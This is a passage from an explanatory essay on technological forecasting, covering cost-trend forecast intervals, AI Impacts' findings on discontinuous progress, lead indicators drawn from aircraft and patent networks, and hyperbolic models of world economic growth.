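Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting with m set to 5. They put themselves in every possible past year and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The reason seems to be that shocks are correlated: a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. To allow for this they added a parameter θ, which they set at 0.63 to match the observed errors. The variance of the forecast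 becomes

K²[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

Their figures for solar panels can be used to calculate a forecast interval for 2030, starting from 2013. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, the drift was −0.10 a year, K was 0.15, m was 33 and τ was 17 years.

1. The central forecast for the logarithm falls by 0.10 × 17 = 1.7. Multiplying $0.82 by e^(−1.7) gives about $0.15.
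2. The term τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33, or about 25.8.
3. The full formula then gives a variance of about 1.07 and a standard deviation of about 1.03.
4. Two standard deviations either way, roughly a 95% interval, means dividing and multiplying $0.15 by e^2.07, which is about 7.9. The interval runs from about $0.02 to $1.18.

The upper end is above the 2013 price, and the model gives about a 5% chance of no fall by 2030. If the same drift and volatility had been estimated from only 5 yearly changes, the interval would run from about half a cent to $4.45, which is too wide to be useful.

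The same calculation can put a margin of error on a date. Suppose a rival technology cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and its price never changes. In the central forecast, solar's price falls to the rival's after ln 3/0.10, or about 11 years, in 2024. But the formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper in 2018 and only a 72% chance in 2030. Even with the rival's price known exactly and 33 yearly price changes to estimate from, the plausible dates span well over a decade.

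Technologies that improve faster have noisier costs, but this doesn't make it less certain when they will reach a given cost. On average, K, the size of a typical cost shock, is about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly improvement rate. A typical shock is therefore worth about 0.8 years of progress for a technology improving at 50% a year, and about 1.8 years for one improving at 2%.

These results have two limitations. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide which ones were improving, so they excluded nuclear power and crude oil using data that a forecaster at the time would not have had. Even with this selection, they report that progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast. Their results are also better evidence about slow technologies than fast ones, because 39 of the 53 series are chemicals, plastics or metals, and only 5 come from computer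 hardware, lasers or genomics.

### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for cases where steady extrapolation would have failed badly. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size in years. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The study calls discontinuities of more than 10 years substantial and those of at least 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity robust if, in the researchers' judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly falls outside it.

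The team examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial discontinuities in 20 of them. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC (height of structures)
- the steamship Great Eastern, 1858 (ship size)
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 (speed of short messages)
- the Paris Gun, 1918 (altitude)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 (speed of passengers and weapons)
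- the George Washington Bridge, 1931 (bridge span)
- nuclear weapons, 1945 (explosive power by weight)
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 (speed of weapons across the Atlantic)
- the ceramic superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 (highest superconducting temperature)

About a third of the trends had a large, robust discontinuity, but the researchers picked these trends because they looked likely to contain jumps. They describe their result as a loose upper bound, and the share among ordinary trends is presumably lower.

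Explosives improved slowly for centuries, then jumped with nuclear weapons. Grace (2020), one of the project's lead researchers, reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that over about a thousand years chemical explosives went from half as effective as the same weight of TNT to twice as effective. The bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as effective as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The team found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence was weak, so a forecaster tracking cost might have seen nothing unusual in 1945.

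The size of the jump made by the 1858 telegraph cable also depends on the metric. Until then, a message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, and AI Impacts estimates that the jump for a 140-character message equaled 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But at 98 words in 16 hours, a text of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month, and its successor took another eight years.

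How far a technology appears to jump ahead of its past trend also depends on the curve used for that trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fitted the earlier data on Royal Navy ships better.

Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a discontinuity of more than 10 years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its predecessors. The image-recognition evidence is limited because the earlier trend covered two years of competition. Neither series includes the language-model benchmarks that forecasters now extrapolate.

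Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to find in fast fields. If a metric doubles every 2 years, a 10-year jump requires a 32-fold increase, and a 100-year jump requires about a quadrillion-fold increase. The roughly 2,000-fold rise in explosive power would have equaled only 22 years of progress at that rate. So computing or AI could have a record of "no large discontinuities" and still have had leaps that would have counted as thousands of years of progress in explosives.

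### Which metrics jump

AI Impacts also sorted the trends by what they measured. A feature is something desirable that is not the technology's main purpose, such as a ship's size. A performance measure, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per worker for a cotton gin, is closer to that purpose. Technical features are physical quantities, such as light intensity, rather than properties of a finished product.

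| Kind of metric | Trends | With a discontinuity | With a large one | Discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

A plausible reason is that engineers can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about 1 mile, but it carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its holds. A measure of overall performance would have included these drawbacks.

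The difference may be smaller than it looks. If the kind of metric made no difference, a gap as wide as 13 of 16 against 2 of 6 would still arise by chance about one time in twenty. The trends also aren't independent, because four of them track the heights of structures and the same pyramids and towers recur in them. Grace adds that product features are relatively easy to measure, so the team could find jumps in them more easily.

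Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021), in *Anticipating the Next Technology*, examined infantry small arms from 1200 to 2018 and found no regular trend in projectile energy. Their figures imply about 110 joules for a longbow arrow, 3,350 for an eighteenth-century musket ball and 1,660 for a modern assault rifle bullet. The rifle makes up for its lighter bullet with range and rate of fire. A composite of speed, range, rate of fire and projectile mass rises smoothly over the eight centuries, partly because Kott and colleagues chose the weights to make it follow a regular curve. Still, the composite shows how a single feature can rise and fall while the weapon as a whole keeps improving.

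### Changes of slope

Extrapolation can fail when a trend's slope changes, even if the trend never jumps. The highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year until the discovery of a new family of ceramics in the 1980s, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. Before that discovery, physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. The 1987 material raised the record by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. But anyone who treated that jump as a one-off and went back to the old slope would have been wrong again within a year, when the record reached about 125 kelvin.

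The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year until around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, when the rate increased to 164. One year then brought as much progress as 91 years at the earlier rate. Yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than 10 years when it compared the records with a single straight line through the whole history. The new records came in such quick succession that none was far from the long-run trend.

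Grace finds at least one sharp change of slope in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of them, a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a discontinuity should expect faster progress to follow.

This seems to conflict with Farmer and Lafond's finding that one constant drift per technology forecasts well. Part of the explanation is that Farmer and Lafond mostly tracked the cost of one kind of product at a time, for a few decades at most, while AI Impacts often tracked an envelope curve (the best performance of any available technology) over centuries. When aeroplanes replaced ships as the fastest way across the Atlantic, the record jumped, but the separate trends for ships and planes need not have changed. Extrapolating a single technology is therefore safer, but a forecaster interested in its function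 also has to consider what might replace it.

### Whether the new trend shows in advance

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, agree that a fast-improving method can overtake a slow-improving one but disagree about how much warning such a replacement gives. Christiano argues that the new method usually starts out worse than the old one, improves visibly, and only then takes the lead, after which progress is faster for a while. For example, there were many bad cars before there were good ones. He thinks exceptions, such as projects with enormous fixed costs, are uncommon. He guesses that big jumps account for about 10% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, on computational problems that people care about.

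Yudkowsky thinks that a powerful new kind of AI could arrive without a long period in which weaker versions would alert people to it. People on his side cite horse breeding. Breeders had made horses about a quarter faster since the mid-1800s, and an investor could have confidently projected that trend until cars made it irrelevant. Early cars attracted little money or attention while they were bad, which left room for rapid improvement once they became useful. Even if such jumps are rare, they can matter more than everything else, because a few technologies have most of the impact.

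The ten events in AI Impacts' study provide some evidence for each side. According to Grace, the missile was foreseeable. A ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, and rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds. Anyone following both could have predicted that the first rocket with enough range would break the record by a wide margin. There were similar early signs for aeroplanes. In 1903 the Wright brothers' machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner six years later, but it could cover only hundreds of feet. By the time a plane could cross the ocean in 1919, it was about four times as fast as a ship. Telegraphs, too, had worked on land before anyone laid a cable under the Atlantic.

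These cases support Christiano's view on visibility. They also show that a new technology can improve smoothly and still cause a jump in the metric people care about, if it is useless for the purpose until it reaches some minimum range or size.

Nuclear weapons fit Yudkowsky's view better. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so there were no earlier, weaker atomic bombs from which to plot a trend. Superconductors fall in between. The first of the new ceramics worked at around 30 kelvin, close to the existing trend, but the record-breaker followed a year later, which left very little time to react. The pyramid, the ship, the bridge and the gun are poor tests of either view, because in each case somebody chose to build something extreme with at least partly familiar methods.

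AI Impacts estimates that large, robust discontinuities accounted for about 14% of the progress in the average trend it studied, which is close to Christiano's guess. The match means little, because AI Impacts favoured trends with jumps and looked mostly at physical technologies, while Christiano was talking about algorithms.

Spotting a weak new trend is also easier than knowing that it will overtake the current record. A forecaster can plot the new trend separately, below the record, and calculate when the two lines would cross, as in the solar example. But AI Impacts looked for dramatic successes and then traced their history. It did not count promising early trends that levelled off before overtaking anything, so its findings don't show how many false alarms a forecaster would have faced for each success like the aeroplane or the missile.

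## Can progress in one technology predict progress in another?

Rocket speeds indicated that intercontinental missiles were coming before any missile had crossed an ocean. Trend correlation, also called forecasting by precursor, is a systematic way of using one technology's progress to predict another's. If airliners reach each speed 15 years after fighters do, a forecaster can predict airliner speeds for the next 15 years from the speeds fighters have already reached, without guessing how fast future fighters will be.

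The method goes back to Lenz (1959), in *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hetman also describes it in his NATO report. It has three steps:

1. Find a technology whose advances pass to another.
2. Measure the lag, which is the number of years between the leader reaching a given level of performance and the follower reaching the same level.
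3. Shift the leader's curve forward by the lag.

Hetman considers the lag the main difficulty, because devices in the two technologies seldom perform at exactly the same level and the forecaster has to interpolate. He would limit the method to cases where good knowledge of both technologies, or a consistent record of lead times, supports the assumption that the technologies follow parallel paths.

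He also describes a variant that doesn't require one trend to lag another. An airline's passenger-miles equal the miles its planes fly, times the average number of seats per plane, times the share of seats filled. The forecaster has to project all three factors but doesn't have to show that one trend influences another, because the relation is true by definition.

Smooth trends can make a lag look more meaningful than it is. Suppose the leader grows exponentially at rate g from a level A, and the follower grows at rate h from a lower level B. The lag between them at performance level x is

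ln(x/B)/h − ln(x/A)/g.

If the two rates are equal, x drops out and the lag is ln(A/B)/g at every level. If the leader grows at 7% and the follower at 5%, the lag lengthens by about 4 years each time the level doubles. Any two quantities that grow at the same rate have a constant lag, even if they are unrelated, so parallel lines on a logarithmic chart are weak evidence of a connection. The evidence is stronger if the leader departs from its trend and the follower later does the same.

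### Fighters and airliners

Hetman's example is a chart of aircraft speed from 1920 to 2000, which shows the speed of transport aircraft rising after that of combat aircraft. The chart marks Mach 2.2 and Mach 2.7 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound), close to the design speeds of Concorde and of the supersonic airliner that Boeing had been developing with US government money. A companion chart extends the speed of combat aircraft along an S-curve towards 17,400 miles an hour, the speed of a satellite in orbit.

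The lag can be estimated roughly from the dates when well-known aircraft entered service.

| Speed | Military aircraft | Airliner | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 550 miles an hour | Lockheed F-80, 1945 | Boeing 707, 1958 | 13 years |
| About Mach 2 | Lockheed F-104, 1958 | Concorde, 1976 | 18 years |
| About Mach 3 | Lockheed SR-71, 1966 | None | 60 years so far |

A forecaster who measured the 13-year lag in 1958 would have expected a Mach 2 airliner in 1971. Concorde entered service five years after that, which is a good result for a technological forecast. Applying the same lag to the SR-71, a reconnaissance plane, would have predicted a Mach 3 airliner in 1979.

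By then the pattern had ended. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Airlines put only 14 Concordes into service and retired the last in 2003. Airliners now cruise at about 85% of the speed of sound, roughly as fast as the 707. Fighters stopped getting faster too. The F-35, which entered American service in 2015, has a top speed of about Mach 1.6, well below the F-104's.

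The forecast assumed that military technology would keep passing to airliners, and for a long time it did. *R&D Contributions to Aviation Progress* (1972), a joint study by the US Defense Department, NASA and the Transportation Department, identified 51 major advances in aviation since 1925 and found that about 70% had military sponsors. On average, an advance entered military use about 3 years after its first demonstration and civil use after about 5. The military's swept-wing jets also gave manufacturers the technology and hardware for the first American jet airliners. But the armed forces began developing fewer large aircraft in the mid-1950s, and less hardware passed directly to airliners. Engineers still managed to build a Mach 2 airliner, Concorde, so a failure to transfer technology doesn't explain why airlines went back to slower planes.

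The lag was also unstable, lengthening from 13 years to 18. Measuring it from Britain's slower Comet, which entered service in 1952, would have given another figure. But an unstable lag would only have made the predicted date too early or too late.

For dates beyond the lag, the forecast also depended on military aircraft continuing to get faster. Fighter speeds did level off, but this can't be what held airliners back, because airliners never caught up with speeds that military aircraft had reached by 1966.

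Finally, trend correlation works only as long as the follower's customers want more of the quantity on the chart. An air force may pay almost any price for speed if it helps a pilot survive. Airlines mostly wanted cheaper seats, since they have to recover fuel costs from their passengers, and they also have to satisfy people living under the flight path. There were signs of this difference at the time. According to the DoD-NASA-DOT study, a government review of civil aviation completed in 1971 gave the highest priority to reducing noise, relieving congestion and improving short-distance services, and listed a possible advanced supersonic airliner among the remaining problems.

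### Technologies that wait for one another

A precursor can also signal that a new technology is about to become possible. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, argues that a field progresses rapidly until it meets a barrier, then slowly until someone overcomes it, sometimes with an advance from another field. Seventeenth-century scientists, including Newton, knew that sailors needed a clock that a ship's motion would not disturb. The solution was a spring-driven timepiece, but good spring steel was hard to make until Benjamin Huntsman developed his crucible process in the 1740s, and John Harrison finished his successful sea watch in 1759. James Watt's steam engines also depended on earlier improvements in iron-making. Ayres concludes that people who understand the technology can foresee many such opportunities, although the exact timing is very hard to predict.

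In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology reliably tends to bring about another, either because the first is a necessary step towards the second or because the second is an application too obvious and attractive to pass up. His main example is whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software. Research towards it might teach engineers enough about the brain to build a different, brain-inspired AI first. Bostrom was mainly interested in how coupling affects the choice of which technologies to speed up, since promoting one may mean accepting whatever is coupled to it.

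A coupling helps a forecaster put technologies in order, but it gives no growth rate and often no firm interval. A necessary precursor sets only an earliest date. Sea watches had to wait for good steel, but having the steel didn't guarantee that anyone would make them. The British government helped by offering a large prize, from 1714, for a method of finding longitude. For Bostrom's other kind of coupling, the forecaster has to judge in advance which applications people will find irresistible. Such judgments can be wrong, as when many people in the 1960s thought the supersonic airliner would be irresistible.

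### Patents as a wider test

Individual cases such as watches and airliners can't show how often one field's progress predicts another's. Patents allow a broader test, because patent offices sort them into fields and each patent cites earlier ones. When patents in one field cite patents in another, the cited field is upstream of the citing one.

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used 1.8 million US patents applied for between 1975 and 2004. From the citation record before 1995, they calculated how often patents in each field cited patents in every other field, one year after the earlier patent, two years after, and so on up to ten. They then used these rates to predict patenting from 1995 to 2004:

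expected patents in field j in year t = Σₖ Σₐ (rate at which j cites k after a years) × (patents in k in year t − a).

The sum covers every other field k and every delay a from 1 to 10 years. It leaves out the field's citations to itself, which are the majority, because a field's past and present patenting can be similar for many reasons unrelated to borrowed knowledge.

For example, chemical coatings had a similar rate of patenting to nuclear and X-ray technology in 1975–84. The nuclear field took about a quarter of its outside knowledge from electrical measuring and testing. Coatings drew a similar share from miscellaneous chemicals, where patenting grew much faster over the next decade than it did in electrical measuring and testing. In the ten years after 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in the nuclear field.

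Across 36 broad fields, 10% more expected patenting went with 8% more actual patenting, and differences in upstream patenting explained 55% of the variation. Part of this is because large fields tend to stay large. After Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for each field's usual size and overall swings in patenting, 10% more expected patenting still went with about 8.5% more actual patenting, but the share of variation explained fell to 14%. Among 353 narrower classes, 10% more expected patenting went with only 3% to 4% more actual patenting.

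They also checked whether the link ran in the other direction, from the fields that use an invention back to the fields that supplied it. If a shared boom had caused the result, the link should have been about equally strong in both directions, but it was stronger from the upstream fields. Patenting in a class was clearly linked to its ten most important upstream classes, and the link faded beyond them. This counts against using one distant field to forecast technology in general.

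The results held when the researchers removed any single broad field, but they depended on keeping at least some of the computer and communication fields. They may therefore depend heavily on one episode, the spread of computing in the late twentieth century. They also aren't a true forecast, because although the citation rates and upstream patents came before the patents they predicted, the researchers estimated the strength of the link from the 1995–2004 outcomes. A forecaster in 1994 wouldn't have known whether a 10% rise in upstream patents meant 3% more patents downstream or 8%.

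### Fields that grow together

A second study comes closer to a real forecasting test. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, used 9.8 million US patents from 1836 to 2017, sorted into about 650 fields. In their model, a field produces new knowledge from its own research and from the existing knowledge in the fields it cites. Its long-run growth rate is

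gᵢ = [αλᵢ + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼgⱼ] / (1 − βWᵢᵢ),

where the sum covers every other field j. Here λᵢ is the growth rate of research effort in field i, α is the effect of that effort, and Wᵢⱼ is the share of field i's citations that go to field j. The parameter β measures how strongly growth depends on existing knowledge.

The paper illustrates this with two fields whose research efforts grow by 2% and 5% a year. Each gives half its citations to the other, and α and β are both 0.5. Without links between the fields, their knowledge would grow at 2% and 5%. With links, it grows at 2.75% and 4.25%, because the slow field gains from the fast one and also holds it back. If research effort in the slow field grew by 4% a year instead, the formula gives knowledge growth of 4.25% in that field and 4.75% in the other, even though the other field's research effort still grows by 5% a year.

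In the patent data, Pichler and colleagues estimated β at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 over ten, so the links between fields are strong. They then fitted their network model to data from 1947 to 2002 and forecast patenting in each field from 2003 to 2017. They compared its forecasts with those of a standard time-series model that predicts each field only from its own past. They measured each model's error as a percentage of the actual number of patents, and the gain as the standard model's error minus the network model's. If the standard model is off by 60% and the network model by 40%, the gain is 20 percentage points.

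| Forecasts for 2003–2017 | Growth of cited fields known | Only data up to 2002 used |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 28 points | 20 points |
| Fields with a gain on average | 86% | 63% |
| Fields with a statistically significant gain | 69% | 41% |
| Fields with a significant loss | 6% | 18% |

A forecaster has only the information used for the right-hand column. The average gain in that column is substantial, but the network model did no better than the standard one in more than a third of fields. The average could also depend heavily on a few fields, because a forecast that is far too high can have an error of several hundred per cent.

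The model links a field's growth to the growth of the fields it cites over the same period. Because it has no lag, it doesn't identify early movers either, and it provides no leading curve that someone could shift forward to get a date. To forecast without future data, it combines each field's estimated research growth with that of the fields it cites, the fields those cite, and so on. This helps in judging whether a slow-growing field that cites fast-growing ones is likely to speed up.

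It may often be impossible to say which technology leads, because technologies influence each other. In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018) looked for sets of patent classes in which every class draws on at least one other member. Classes in such a set averaged about twice as many patent applications a year as the rest at the start of the data, and about ten times as many by 2011. If two fields keep contributing to each other's growth, which one appears to lead may depend on the start date the forecaster chooses.

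### What patent counts leave out

All these studies predict the number of patents, but a forecaster usually cares about what machines can do or what they cost. Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a domain is a poor guide to how fast it improves. Pichler and colleagues leave for future work the question of how patenting and a field's position in the network translate into lower costs.

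Counting patents also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough. Acemoglu and colleagues say they study normal science and innovation, and don't know whether large leaps spread in the same way. Pichler and colleagues keep the number of fields fixed, so their model can't show a new field emerging. They also use the latest classification system for the whole period, so their test forecasts from 2002 using categories that patent offices partly drew up later. Inventors can also keep a discovery secret, and changes in the law can alter how readily people in one field apply for patents. Controlling for the overall yearly level of patenting doesn't remove the effect of a change in a single field.

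### How a lag drifts

Economists have used lead indicators for much longer than technology forecasters and have tested them more carefully. In 1937, the US Treasury Secretary asked the National Bureau of Economic Research which statistics would best show when the recession was ending. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns produced a list in six weeks. Geoffrey Moore expanded it in 1950, using data up to 1938 to choose eight series that usually turned before the economy did, including share prices, new orders for durable goods and the average working week in manufacturing.

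In *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, Moore (1983) checked how this list had performed at the twelve peaks and troughs of the US economy between 1948 and 1975.

| Eight leading series | Record up to 1938 | 1948–1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead at peaks | 6 months | 12 months |
| Average lead at troughs | 5 months | 2 months |
| Cases in which the series led at peaks | 80% | 89% |
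| Cases in which the series led at troughs | 81% | 71% |

The order of events stayed mostly the same, but the intervals changed. The average lead doubled at peaks and fell by more than half at troughs. Leads varied even more between individual peaks, averaging 21 months before the 1957 downturn and 6 months before the 1973 downturn. The series were still useful as a warning of a coming recession, but they were a poor guide to the month it would start.

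A change in what a series measures can also weaken its relationship with other series. Moore also studied five series that usually turned after the economy did. They missed 13% of turning points in the early data and 27% after 1948. He attributes the increase partly to milder recessions and partly to inflation, because four of the five were in current dollars and kept rising while the economy shrank. A technology forecaster who uses prices that aren't adjusted for inflation runs the same risk.

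Forecasters could check these indicators against twelve turning points in the economy over 27 years. The aircraft table has only two completed lags, one of 13 years followed by one of 18. With so few cases, a forecaster can't tell whether the difference is ordinary variation or the start of a long drift.

### What a lead indicator has to show

Smooth trends are so easy to line up that a forecaster needs to identify a causal path before relying on a lead indicator. The forecaster should be able to name what passes from the first technology to the second, such as a material, component or technique, and who will pay for it there. The path from fighters to airliners was unusually well documented, but the forecast still failed for lack of buyers.

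The lag also has to be reasonably stable over several separate movements, including changes of pace. If it varies, the forecast should be a range. Using both lags in the aircraft table would have put the Mach 3 airliner between 1979 and 1984. That range would still have been wrong, because it allowed for an uncertain delay but not for the possibility that airlines wouldn't want the plane.

Finally, the indicator has to succeed on data that played no part in choosing it. Moore wanted trials on data that preferably did not exist when the method was devised. This matters more as the number of candidates grows. If a forecaster tested all 1,757 of Singh's domains as leading indicators of some target, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 88 would pass even if none had a real connection to the target. The forecaster should therefore choose the leader, the lag and the measure of success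 using data from one period, then run the test on data from a later one. Inman, Anderson and Harmon divided their data this way in *Predicting U.S. Fighter Jet Introductions from 1944 to 1982* to compare two forecasting methods. They used fighters that first flew between 1944 and 1960 to predict the first flights of those introduced from 1960 to 1982.

Transformative change is too rare for a test like this. A forecaster can check whether a candidate indicator predicted smaller changes, but then has to argue that a much larger change would follow the same path with a similar lag.

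## Should forecasters extrapolate the growth of the world economy?

World output is one of the few metrics whose record already includes transformative change. The agricultural and industrial revolutions both appear in it as large, lasting rises in the growth rate, so a forecaster can check how past transformations related to the trend before them. Output also combines the effects of every technology, roughly weighted by what people will pay for them, so forecasters don't have to decide in advance whether energy, computing or something not yet invented will matter most. A forecaster whose target is Karnofsky's "explosive growth" (more than 30% a year) also doesn't need to estimate a lag between change in the metric and the transformation, because the target is itself a rate of output growth.

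The hard part of extrapolating the world economy's growth is choosing which curve to use. Some economists see long periods of exponential growth separated by abrupt accelerations. Others see a single hyperbolic curve, with the growth rate rising since people began farming. Extrapolating either pattern leads to growth far faster than any in history, but at different dates.

### Hanson's growth modes

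In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) treats history as a handful of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. He started from a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), who had combined estimates of world population and income per person to estimate world output back to 1 million BC. Hanson replaced the figures before 10,000 BC with two newer population estimates, which extended the series back to 2 million BC and gave him 54 data points.

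A sum of four exponentials fitted the series with an average error of 1.8%. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious era and seemed only to smooth the way into the industrial one. Hanson therefore tried three exponentials, joined by the formula

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where x and y are the contributions of the old and new modes. If a is 1, this is a simple sum. A large a makes the growth rate switch abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old, and an a near 0 makes the change gradual. The best fit had an a of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, with an average error of 1.7%. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

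| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Growth it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 580-fold so far |

The farming economy grew about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 144 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next growth mode speeds up by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 9 to 16 days. In the final version of his paper, from December 2000, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time of days might appear within a century.

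The forecast of a doubling time measured in days depends on counting industry as a single growth mode. The sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, but each of its modes grows faster than the one before by a factor of anywhere from about 4 to 270. Dividing its 15-year industrial doubling time by those factors gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to 4 years.

The early data are also weak. Only two population estimates support the hunting mode before 10,000 BC, and one of them, half a million people around 750,000 BC, appears to contain a mistake. David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, multiplied the source's figures for inhabited area and population density and got nearly 10 million. That is more than the 4 million usually assumed for 10,000 BC, so there would be no growth for the hunting mode to describe. Hanson himself calls the data on foragers and early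 farmers pretty poor in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*.

### Growth that rises with size

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer offers a reason why growth might accelerate continuously. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Since using an idea doesn't use it up, doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves. He also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that better technology makes the population larger rather than richer.

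Write output as Y = Ap^α, where A is technology, p is population, α is a constant between 0 and 1, and the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is Ap^(α−1). If that stays at subsistence level, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Technology grows at the rate cp, where c measures inventiveness per person, so the growth rate of population is

cp/(1 − α).

This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1, plus a mechanism to explain it. In Kremer's data, population growth rises from about 0.0003% a year a million years ago to 2% in the 1960s. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those that started with more people grew faster in both technology and population. This comparison is useful evidence for the mechanism because it doesn't depend on the shape of one curve.

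Kremer's fuller model allows for the slowdown in population growth since the 1960s. If population takes time to respond to better technology, incomes rise slowly, and people have fewer children once incomes are high. New ideas then make people richer instead of more numerous, which is a reason to extrapolate output instead of population. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the growth rate of output in DeLong's series also rises roughly in proportion to the size of the economy.

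A more general version lets the growth rate g rise as some power b of output:

g = sY^b,

where s is a constant. With b equal to 0, growth is exponential. With any b above 0, output reaches infinity at a finite date, which a forecaster can work out from b and the current growth rate:

1. A 1% rise in output raises the growth rate by b%. Since output is growing at rate g, the growth rate itself grows at rate bg, so dg/dt = bg².
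2. It follows that 1/g falls by b every year.
3. Growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, which takes 1/(b × g) years from today.

If growth is 3% a year and b is 0.5, 1/g starts at 33.3 and falls by 0.5 a year, so it reaches zero, and growth becomes infinite, in about 67 years. The first doubling of output takes 19.5 years, the next 13.8 and the one after that 9.8. Growth passes 30% a year after 60 years, when the economy is 100 times its original size. A forecast of explosive growth therefore doesn't require growth to become infinite, since the pattern only has to hold until about 7 years before that date. The date is sensitive to b, however, and halving b to 0.25 doubles the wait to 133 years.

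### Adding shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated b from world output since 10,000 BC. His series begins at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people each living on $400 a year, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Earlier writers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated the gaps between curve and data as errors. Roodman built randomness into the growth process itself, in a form that he sums up informally as

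growth rate = sY^b + δ + ε,

where δ is a constant that mainly represents depreciation and ε is a random shock at each instant. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so shocks can shift the whole course of history. In his account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman shows twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one of them, and in others it still hasn't done so by AD 5000.

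Roodman's preferred estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, his model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data give medians from 2041 to 2060. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) put the date at 2052, give or take 10 years. Roodman's model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, but that figure assumes the equation is right and will stay right.

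He argues that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. Standard growth models produce a constant growth rate because economists assume that technology improves at a constant rate. Growth can accelerate if society instead invests in technology as it does in everything else. For example, an economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. If a generation's investment doubles labour, capital and skills, output doubles. If it also doubles technology, output doubles again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds 4 units of each input, raising each from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 9, to 36. Growth in such models can accelerate even if new ideas become harder to find, because a larger economy spends more looking for them.

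Roodman does not expect infinite output, because innovations take time to spread and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy. When his model included natural resources that production uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the model's infinity as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could go sharply up or down. Korotayev, who also finds hyperbolic patterns in history, thinks the critical date is more likely to mark an inflection point, after which development gradually slows.

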